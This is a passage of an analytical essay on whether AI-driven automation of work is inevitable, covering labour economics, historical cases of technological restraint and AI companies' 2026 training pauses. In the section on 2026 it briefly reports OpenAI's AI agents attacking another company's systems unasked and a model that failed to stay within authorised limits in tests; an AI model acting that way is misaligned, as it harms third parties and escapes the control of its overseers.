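Evidence from 2025 shows firms using AI as both a tool and a substitute. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an analysis of a million chatbot conversations and a million requests that businesses had sent through its programming interface. Users handed a task over to the AI in about half of the conversations, and businesses did so in 77% of their requests. The sample covers only one company's customers, and someone who hands over a task may still have a job. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* similarly predicts that AI will soon write most code without immediately eliminating most software jobs, just as compilers took over the writing of machine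 code without eliminating programmers.

There are some signs of job losses among young workers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment fell where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, but they found no similar fall where people mainly used it for help. So the choice between automation and augmentation already seems to matter for workers, although three years of data is too little to tell whether augmentation will last.

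### Drago's countermarkets

Drago hopes to make augmentation last by changing who builds AI and who buys it. He thinks few people can advance the most capable systems, so their choice of employer matters a great deal. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. He also expects automation to create a "countermarket", in which people threatened with replacement buy tools that keep them employable. Individual customers outnumber firms and adopt new products faster, so developers of these tools would get more feedback and could cut costs sooner. Drago's precedent is solar power, which subsidies supported until mass production made it cheap.

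The influence researchers gain from a talent shortage lasts only as long as the shortage. If enough of them refused to work on automation, progress would slow, but high salaries would attract replacements, and AI may eventually do much of the research itself. On this point, determinists seem right that refusal only delays automation, unless people use the delay to change something else.

The countermarket has a different weakness, which is that an assisted worker costs a wage as well as the price of the tool. Mass production can make the tool almost free, as it made solar panels cheap, but cutting the wage that far would defeat the purpose. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and uses a tool that costs $10 an hour. Even if the tool becomes free, a machine that does equally good work alone for $20 an hour is still cheaper. The worker then stays competitive only by adding at least $10 an hour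 of value that the machine doesn't.

Drago thinks people can add knowledge that isn't written down, as well as taste and judgment. His company, Workshop Labs, is building AI models trained on one person's data and controlled by that person. But if such a model learned what its owner knows, it could do the work without them. Their protection would then come from owning the model, so Drago's plan seems to work better as a way to spread the income from automation than as a way to keep human labour necessary. He partly accepts this, since he also wants technologies that would pay people even if augmentation stopped being competitive on every task.

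Drago also thinks the opportunity is brief. Once enough people lose their incomes and can't buy the tools, the countermarket shrinks. Augmentation might then become too expensive to revive, even if it had once been promising, which would be a case of lock-in. He says neither he nor Mechanize can guarantee that their respective approaches will work.

### The Turing trap

Brynjolfsson makes the broader objection that markets favour automation more than they should. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks the goal of imitating people leads to what he calls the Turing trap, in which machines substitute for workers, who then lose bargaining power and with it their means of changing the outcome.

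Researchers and managers both have reasons to favour automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign a business, and labour is the largest cost in almost every company. Neither group bears the damage that unemployment does to families and towns.

Brynjolfsson argues that automation is also less ambitious. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work of his day, the Greeks would have had free clay pots and automated bloodletting but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

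This is a good argument if machines can do only existing jobs. But the founders expect machines that can also do any new jobs that appear, and a history in which only people could fill new jobs is a poor guide to that situation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) adds that the line between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have done too little to test it. Brynjolfsson's main example of augmentation is Amazon, which gave shoppers a new way to find books, but a bookseller who lost her shop to Amazon might not call it augmentation.

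Taxes may strengthen the bias. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxes labour too heavily compared with capital, so firms automate more than is good for society. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, quotes their estimates of the tax rates as about 25% for labour and 5% for equipment and software. If those rates applied to everything an employer spent, a worker who took home $100 would cost $133, and a machine whose owner kept $100 would cost $105. The firm would save money by choosing the machine even if the machine used a quarter more resources than the worker.

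Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax system would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. Michel questions whether capital is undertaxed and warns that extreme taxes on AI would drive its development abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in "The Wrong Kind of AI?" (2020) that large technology companies steer AI research towards automation and that public funding no longer does enough to offset their influence.

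These policies could shift many decisions in which a worker and a machine cost nearly the same. The determinist is right that they would not save a job that a machine could do for a hundredth of the wage. But slowing automation can still change where wages end up. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. When automation is slow, speeding it up makes wages grow faster. Beyond a threshold, speeding it up further makes them grow more slowly, and if automation is fast enough, wages stop growing and labour's share of income falls to zero. A government could therefore get a different result by keeping the pace below the threshold, whereas postponing the same rapid change would only gain time.

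### Income without wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He published these estimates nine months before the Mechanize essay. He starts from a standard formula for output, *Y* = *AL*^*a* *K*^*b*, in which *A* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital. A competitive wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

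wage = *aAL*^(*a*−1) *K*^*b*

AI that can fully replace workers adds to *L*. In an example where *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3, and fixed resources such as land account for the remaining 0.1, the wage falls by 60% if the number of workers, human and artificial, grows tenfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by 21%, because the amount of land stays the same. If both grew a thousandfold, technology would have to become twice as productive to keep the wage at its original level.

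Barnett thinks technology may improve fast enough to raise wages for many years. He doesn't think this can continue forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. Before AGI, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. Machines that need less energy than a person would remove that floor.

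Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result for wages. In his model, total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, because a group of workers could always leave the AI economy and produce what they used to. But wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income approaches zero. He and Barnett disagree mainly about scarce resources. Workers who set up an economy without AI would need land and energy, and AI owners might outbid them for both. Restrepo admits that his proof fails in that case, but expects AI to increase the supply of such resources. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, partly because workers have already been through much automation, and being better off than before computers doesn't show that more automation will help them.

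For now, less extreme automation may even raise wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that it would do so in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, although labour's share of income would fall. Their result concerns economies that still need workers, so it doesn't contradict Barnett's forecast.

Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect people to live on investments, welfare and property. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. They compare humanity's future to the position of Qatari citizens, who live very well while migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. They admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this risk small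 for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

Drago objects that many other states rich in oil have treated their people badly. A government that depends on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its citizens, and he expects one that depends on AI revenue to behave the same way. The founders reply that rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for a century, much of it on people who don't work. Pensioners are good evidence for this, but they can vote, and they have working children who would otherwise have to support them. No democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens' labour, so nobody knows how generous one would remain.

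Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns, as some places do with oil or land. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power is a reason to do this early, while governments still depend on workers' taxes and workers can still strike.

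## Have societies refused or redirected valuable technologies?

Mechanize's founders think people can refuse a technology only when an alternative can do the same job, and they believe no alternative could do the job of full automation. Unlike the idea of a fixed tech tree, this rule makes predictions that can be tested against history.

### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues base the rule on the contrast between nuclear power, which other fuels could replace, and nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. If they are right, restraint should last when a technology has a good substitute and fail when it offers a unique capability with quick, overwhelming gains.

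Nuclear power fits the rule less well than the founders suggest, because coal was a poor substitute for it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Rick Korzekwa, AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Countries that blocked nuclear plants have sometimes also lost thousands of lives a year.

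The price of nuclear power also depends partly on how much societies restrain it. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has raised construction costs in the United States tenfold. If resistance can make a technology uncompetitive, the fact that it has cheaper rivals doesn't show that it was easy to resist.

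### Collections of cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated and 14 that the group has not investigated.

Heninger's cases include nuclear power and geoengineering, which here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year and its global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries don't do it because nobody has shown that the risks are small. Opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups has held back the research needed to show this.

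The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this partly to the incentives of regulators, who take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

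The studies suggest that social norms can outweigh large incentives, especially when enforceable rules back them, and that scientists have the most influence early on. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

But it isn't clear how strong the temptations were. A vaccine maker could not have collected most of the value of ending a pandemic early, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own findings. The project also covers only cases where restraint succeeded, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it fails.

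Matthijs Maas has a larger, looser collection of about 160 candidate cases. He says that many need much more analysis and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes technologies that people delayed or abandoned for almost any reason, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and electric cars. Maas says electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers considered petrol engines more masculine. Early batteries were also heavy and gave a short range, so a determinist could cite the same case as support.

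Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is, because people remember the weapons that governments built better than the ones they abandoned. Observers may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked. The warning is fair, but someone looking for restraint may just as easily credit a government with scruples when its engineers had failed.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists further examples from medicine and other fields. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that slowing a technology down out of caution is common.

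### Eight cases

The following cases cover both refusal to build a technology and efforts to stop others from getting it.

| Technology | Incentive | Who held it back, and how | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence and prestige | Most states that considered them, through a 1968 treaty, alliances and outside pressure | Since the 1960s | Still holds for most states, but nine have the bomb |
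| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | The United States alone in 1969, then most states by a 1972 treaty | Since 1969 | Still holds officially, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | New medicines and scientific fame | Biologists, by a voluntary pause and then safety rules | Pause of seven months, strict rules for a few years | Safeguards, and evidence of lower risk |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | Fertility treatment, prevention of disease | Governments and scientists, by laws and norms | Since the 1990s | Still holds for cloning, but one scientist edited embryos that became children |
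| Mirror bacteria | Long-lasting drugs | Scientists, by public appeal | Since 2024 | Still holds, though nobody can build them yet |
| Supersonic airliners | Faster travel | US Congress cut funding, and regulators banned flights over land | Ban dates from 1973 | A presidential order in 2025 to lift the ban |
| Silk production | Income from exports | Chinese rulers, by secrecy and export controls | At least six centuries in the West | Smuggled silkworm eggs |
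| Firearms in Japan | Military strength | The Tokugawa government, by licensing and control of gunsmiths | About 250 years | Western warships in the 1850s |

Nuclear weapons, the founders' best example, were built but spread less than President John F. Kennedy feared. In 1963 he worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. By Maas's count, states started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

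A determinist can answer that countries such as West Germany and Japan had a substitute for the bomb, because the United States promised to defend them. That is largely true, but governments created that substitute by negotiating alliances. If an agreement can serve as a substitute, a technology's unique capability doesn't determine whether states can do without it. The founders' other reply, that one generation is too short a test, is also weak here, because most states have done without the bomb for two or three generations.

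The nuclear case gives less support to people who want to prevent a technology altogether. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson that a proposal which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to that country's rivals.

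The claim that people gave up nothing decisive is stronger for biological weapons. The weapons are slow and hard to aim, and the United States already had nuclear arms when President Richard Nixon ended its biological weapons programme. But the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear arms, signed the treaty banning them and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. Two governments with similar knowledge and substitutes made opposite choices, so the technology alone didn't determine the outcome. The Soviet programme also shows the risk of relying on a treaty without inspectors, and this treaty still has none.

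Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, to plan safeguards, but they never planned to give up the technology. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming most of them. The safeguards included weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The technology went ahead, as determinists would expect, but the pause meant that safeguards came before the riskier experiments.

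Barnett and colleagues reply that human cloning gives no quick competitive advantage. This is a good answer for states, since a cloned child needs twenty years to grow up, but a weaker one for clinics, which could sell the service at once. Companies already charge about $50,000 to clone a dog, and some bereaved parents might pay far more to clone a child. High failure rates in cloned animals may deter clinics as much as ethics does.

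Inheritable gene editing shows that scientists can continue to hold back from a technology after one of them has used it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists didn't rush to copy him. The substitutes test partly explains this, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. The restraint may be weakening, since an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

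Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might let them evade immune systems and natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* against doing so. They thought making them would take at least another decade, so nobody has yet turned down an immediate profit. The case fits the finding that scientists have most influence early, but it is little evidence of whether restraint will last.

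Supersonic airliners are evidence for determinism. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about half the usual time from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than slower aircraft, and airlines flew only 14 of them. Regulation made the economics worse by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles. As with nuclear power, we can't tell how much cheaper the aircraft would have become with a larger market.

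Silk is the longest case. Chinese rulers kept the method of making it from the West for at least six centuries after the silk trade began, though it reached Korea and Japan earlier. Around 552, monks brought silkworm eggs to the Byzantine emperor Justinian. The rulers were protecting their income rather than refusing a technology, but they still delayed its spread for far longer than a generation. In his essay on premodern evidence, Maas points out that slower change can make it easier to isolate the effects of a single innovation, which is a reason not to dismiss such cases.

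Japan's supposed abandonment of guns is weaker evidence. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), and Maas lists it as a 250-year ban. The historian David Howell showed in "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) that villagers kept large numbers of guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops. The government regulated guns and did little to improve them, but it had few wars to fight. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, the Japanese rearmed quickly, as the theory of military competition predicts.

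### Where controls failed

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of failed control besides nuclear weapons. In one, Catholic monarchs tried to restrict printing through licences and censorship, but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. In the most drastic attempt, Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535, then backed down about six weeks later. But most rulers wanted printing presses and objected only to some of what was printed, so this was a failure to control how people used a technology. By contrast, the Ottoman government didn't license its first Turkish-language press until 1727. Historians dispute whether earlier sultans had banned printing or readers preferred manuscripts.

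Britain's ban on exporting machinery is a better example. The laws went back to the eighteenth century, and Parliament also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had learned how Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines worked, left anyway in 1789. He built copies in Rhode Island the next year, about twenty years after Arkwright patented his first spinning machine. Britain allowed free export of machinery in 1843.

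The founders' last example is strong encryption, which the United States classified as a munition. They say the controls on it collapsed within five years in the 1990s as software spread over the internet. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the same arms-export rules held back private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The controls were older than the founders' account suggests, and they failed once anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost.

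These failures suggest a different rule from the substitutes test. A technology seems easier to control when it depends on something scarce that others can guard or see. Slater could memorize the design of a spinning machine, and a programmer could send encryption software abroad in seconds. But a government that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous plants to produce. Like nuclear weapons, silk had no good substitute, but nobody could make it without living silkworms. A dozen hand-picked cases can't prove this rule, but it explains the nuclear case better than the founders' rule does.

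### What a delay can buy

The founders could accept much of this and say that restraint has only postponed technologies people will eventually build, which is true in some cases. But Grace suspects that people treat any delay that doesn't last forever as no delay at all.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the value of delaying a technology. In the model, people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is irreversible, but waiting also has a downside because people are impatient. Restraint today keeps open the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

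Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and -20 if it is dangerous, and there is a 25% chance that it is dangerous. Building it now is worth 2.5 on average. Suppose also that waiting ten years would reveal whether it is dangerous, but would reduce all gains and losses by a fifth.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 2.5 |
| Wait, then build only if it is safe | 6 |
| Wait, then build whatever the danger | 2 |
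| Wait, cut the chance of danger to 10%, then build regardless | 5.6 |

Even if nobody can refuse the technology, waiting can be worth almost as much as being able to refuse, provided people use the time to reduce the danger. If they don't, waiting is a mistake. The founders would object to the numbers because they think automation has enormous benefits and a delay would lead to deaths. That disagreement is about the harms and benefits of waiting, and showing that the technology is inevitable wouldn't settle it.

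*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if AI is delayed to allow more safety research, each extra year would eventually add more risk than the research removed, because somebody might develop another dangerous technology in the meantime.

### Changing the order

The aim of differential technological development is to have the safer technology ready before the dangerous one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes a demanding version, in which governments delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while funding safety research. A milder version involves only speeding up the safer technology, without delaying the dangerous one.

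*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes an early objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that people could inhibit the harmful ones only by eliminating all technological progress. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. This is a serious objection to suppressing a field of knowledge, but a weaker one to favouring one product over another. For example, governments could subsidise solar panels and not coal plants, even though both rely on modern physics.

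Solar power is Drago's main example. In "Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?" (2020), Max Roser reported that solar modules cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The price fell by about 20% with each doubling of total installed capacity. At that rate, increasing capacity about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, cuts the price by 89%.

Solar panels needed buyers while they were still expensive. Satellites provided an early market, and governments later paid households and firms to install panels. Under a law passed in 2000, Germany guaranteed new solar owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the usual wholesale price. Larger orders let manufacturers build bigger factories and gain experience, a learning process that nuclear power lost.

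The price curve alone doesn't prove that subsidies caused the whole fall, because people also buy more panels when they get cheaper, and progress in electronics helped. Renewables also haven't replaced fossil fuels. The energy think tank Ember found that they produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and much of that came from hydroelectric dams. Drago's figure of close to half of electricity production better fits their share of the world's generating capacity. Still, the subsidies made a competitive substitute available much sooner than private buyers would have.

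Economists study such effects as directed technical change, the idea that prices and market sizes influence what people invent. Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested it in "Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change" (2016), using car industry patents from 80 countries. They compared firms that sold in different markets and so faced different fuel prices, including taxes. When fuel cost 10% more, firms took out about 10% more patents on clean technologies such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines.

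A firm that would have taken out 20 clean patents and 80 dirty ones would therefore take out about 22 and 75. This shift is modest but can grow, since Aghion and colleagues also found that firms produced more clean patents if they already had more of them or if their inventors worked near others developing clean technology. They measured patents rather than cars on the road, but their study is good evidence that a tax can redirect invention as well as slow it down.

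"The Environment and Directed Technical Change" (2012), an earlier paper by Daron Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, presents a model in which a temporary push might be enough to redirect innovation. If clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, governments can tax the dirty one and subsidise research on the clean one until it is ahead, and then stop. Firms will keep developing the clean technology because it is more profitable. As in the founders' test, the availability of substitutes matters, but in this model policy can improve them.

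In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as refrigerants, could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical company DuPont looked for substitutes, dropped most of the work around 1980 when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as regulation approached. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs and later to phase them out almost completely. Someone applying the substitutes test in 1980 would have found no good replacement for many uses of CFCs and might have concluded that restraint would fail.

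### What carries over to AI

Like nuclear technology, the most capable AI systems require specialised equipment, in their case large numbers of chips for training. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI requires large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. Even then, a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. Once a model exists, people can copy it as easily as encryption software, so controls have to work before or during training, or keep the finished model from leaking.

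Chips may also give regulators only a temporary advantage. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that smuggling and ordinary trade are spreading chips to more places, and that better methods of distributed training could let developers use many small, untracked sites instead of one large one.

The incentives to develop AI are harder to resist than those in most of the historical cases. An AI company can sell each improved model, whereas a government developing a bomb gets little until it has one. Maas wrote in 2022 that past restraint often involved long projects with uncertain payoffs and no profitable intermediate products, a single institution in charge, or strong public aversion, and he considered these features absent or weaker in AI. Norms among researchers may also restrain AI research less than they did geoengineering, because thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

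Partial success may not be enough either. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine states lowered the danger without removing it. AI Impacts points out that if a single powerful AI system could threaten the whole world, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate. This objection applies much more to catastrophic AI than to the automation of work, where there is some value in each job that stays with a person.

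Differential development is easier to attempt because it doesn't require persuading every rival to stop. But von Neumann's objection applies more strongly to AI than to energy. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. This made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so work meant to make AI safer also sped up its adoption. Defences that developers of dangerous systems can't easily reuse, such as better protective equipment against engineered viruses, are closer to the solar case.

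The nuclear and CFC cases also suggest that timing matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most fail. *The Closing Window* adds that there is no clear point at which restraint becomes impossible, so a government that waits for certainty about the danger could lose the chance to restrain the technology without noticing.

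## Can AI development be slowed or redirected now?

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, repeatedly stopped or postponed work they could have done and had commercial reasons to do. That year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continued to argue that stopping AI was not feasible. These events test technocalvinism more directly than the cases of silk and nuclear power can, although they cover only months.

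### What Amodei thinks is possible

In April 2025 Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI's progress was "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". But he thought people could easily change the order in which they built things, what they used AI for and how they introduced it to society. He therefore accepted the first of the five claims, that humanity will eventually build AI of a given kind, but rejected the claims that the order and form of development are fixed. He also argued for differential technological development, because he wanted researchers to learn how to read the inner workings of AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

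In a footnote about slowing AI development rather than stopping it, Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries could slow down, because AI was worth so much money. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, but he didn't think such evidence existed yet.

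His next major essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He called the belief that disaster was inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He asked for limited rules at first, and stronger ones if evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared. He argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down. He thought a slight slowdown was possible, but only if democracies kept advanced chips away from their rivals.

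By September he was asking for much more. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company's systems without anyone asking them to. He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, just as they would learn little about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

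In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but insisted that companies slow down enough to proceed safely.

His view of stopping has stayed the same since 2025, but his view of slowing down changed a good deal between January and September. Both of his reasons for the change concern whether slowing down is wise, not whether rivals have become easier to restrain. But in 2025 he had said that the possibility of a slowdown depended on evidence of danger, and the events of the summer seem to have convinced him that the danger was real. In the models of competition discussed earlier, rivals who share that fear gain less from racing alone, so evidence of danger can also make a slowdown more feasible.

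In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, which the phrase "infeasible and undesirable" leaves open. If they all joined, Amodei would no longer have to worry about authoritarian states. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, would remain, but they are reasons for not wanting a pause. If those reasons are decisive, Anthropic is building AI because it has chosen to, and the claim that nobody could stop AI development adds little to the argument. Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that safe AI is impossible, but doesn't explain how he would find that out.

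### What the companies did

Most of the events of 2026 are relevant to the fourth claim, that nobody can change the outcome. They differ in who acted and for how long.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the five claims |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Supports "nobody can change this", if "nobody" means a single company |
| July | AI company employees published a letter on pacing | Weak evidence against "nobody can change this", since the letter asks for tools that people have yet to develop |
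| August | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Refutes "nobody can change this" for a single company over a few weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | The same, apparently at a higher cost |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak evidence against a fixed form |
| September | White House accord and US–China dialogue | Little evidence yet of whether states can change the outcome |
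| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model | Evidence against a fixed order, if better safeguards arrive first |

These events matter for the fifth claim, about blame, because a company that pauses shows that it could choose when to continue. They are not evidence about whether humanity will eventually build full automation.

The best evidence for the determinists is that in February Anthropic, a company founded to be unusually careful, gave up a safety promise for the reason that the theory of competition predicts. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's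 reason for rewriting the policy as a collective action problem, meaning that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do.

By June, Anthropic was arguing for a pause that several companies would join. It conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree on what should start it, what should end it and who should oversee it.

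The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", similarly called for government support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, is by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The paper uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level, and suggests that domestic rules may be a good place to start. The letter shows that some of the people whom competition supposedly drives forward would like the means to slow down.

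The pauses began soon afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came at "a real competitive cost", but nobody outside the company has measured it.

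These pauses show that developers have some control, which Mechanize's founders don't deny. They accept that people can delay a technology. To contradict them, a pause would have to last much longer or lead to a different kind of AI.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes a little closer to affecting what kind of AI people get. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But OpenAI still had the model. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* covers the response to Amodei's September essay from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies can choose to keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right,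 restraint will affect products more than research. A company could even use a model it considers too dangerous to sell to help build the next one.

Agreements between governments and companies have not yet stopped any AI development. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about advanced AI. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline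 in 1963 but didn't sign their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles until nine years later.

### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

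The company has moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei has also promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. That promise is a better test of restraint than the original postponement, because Anthropic may have to keep it while a rival pulls ahead.

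How much a six-week delay matters depends on the size of a company's lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and hostile account, reports Amodei's estimate that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But Anthropic would need between nine and seventeen such delays to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

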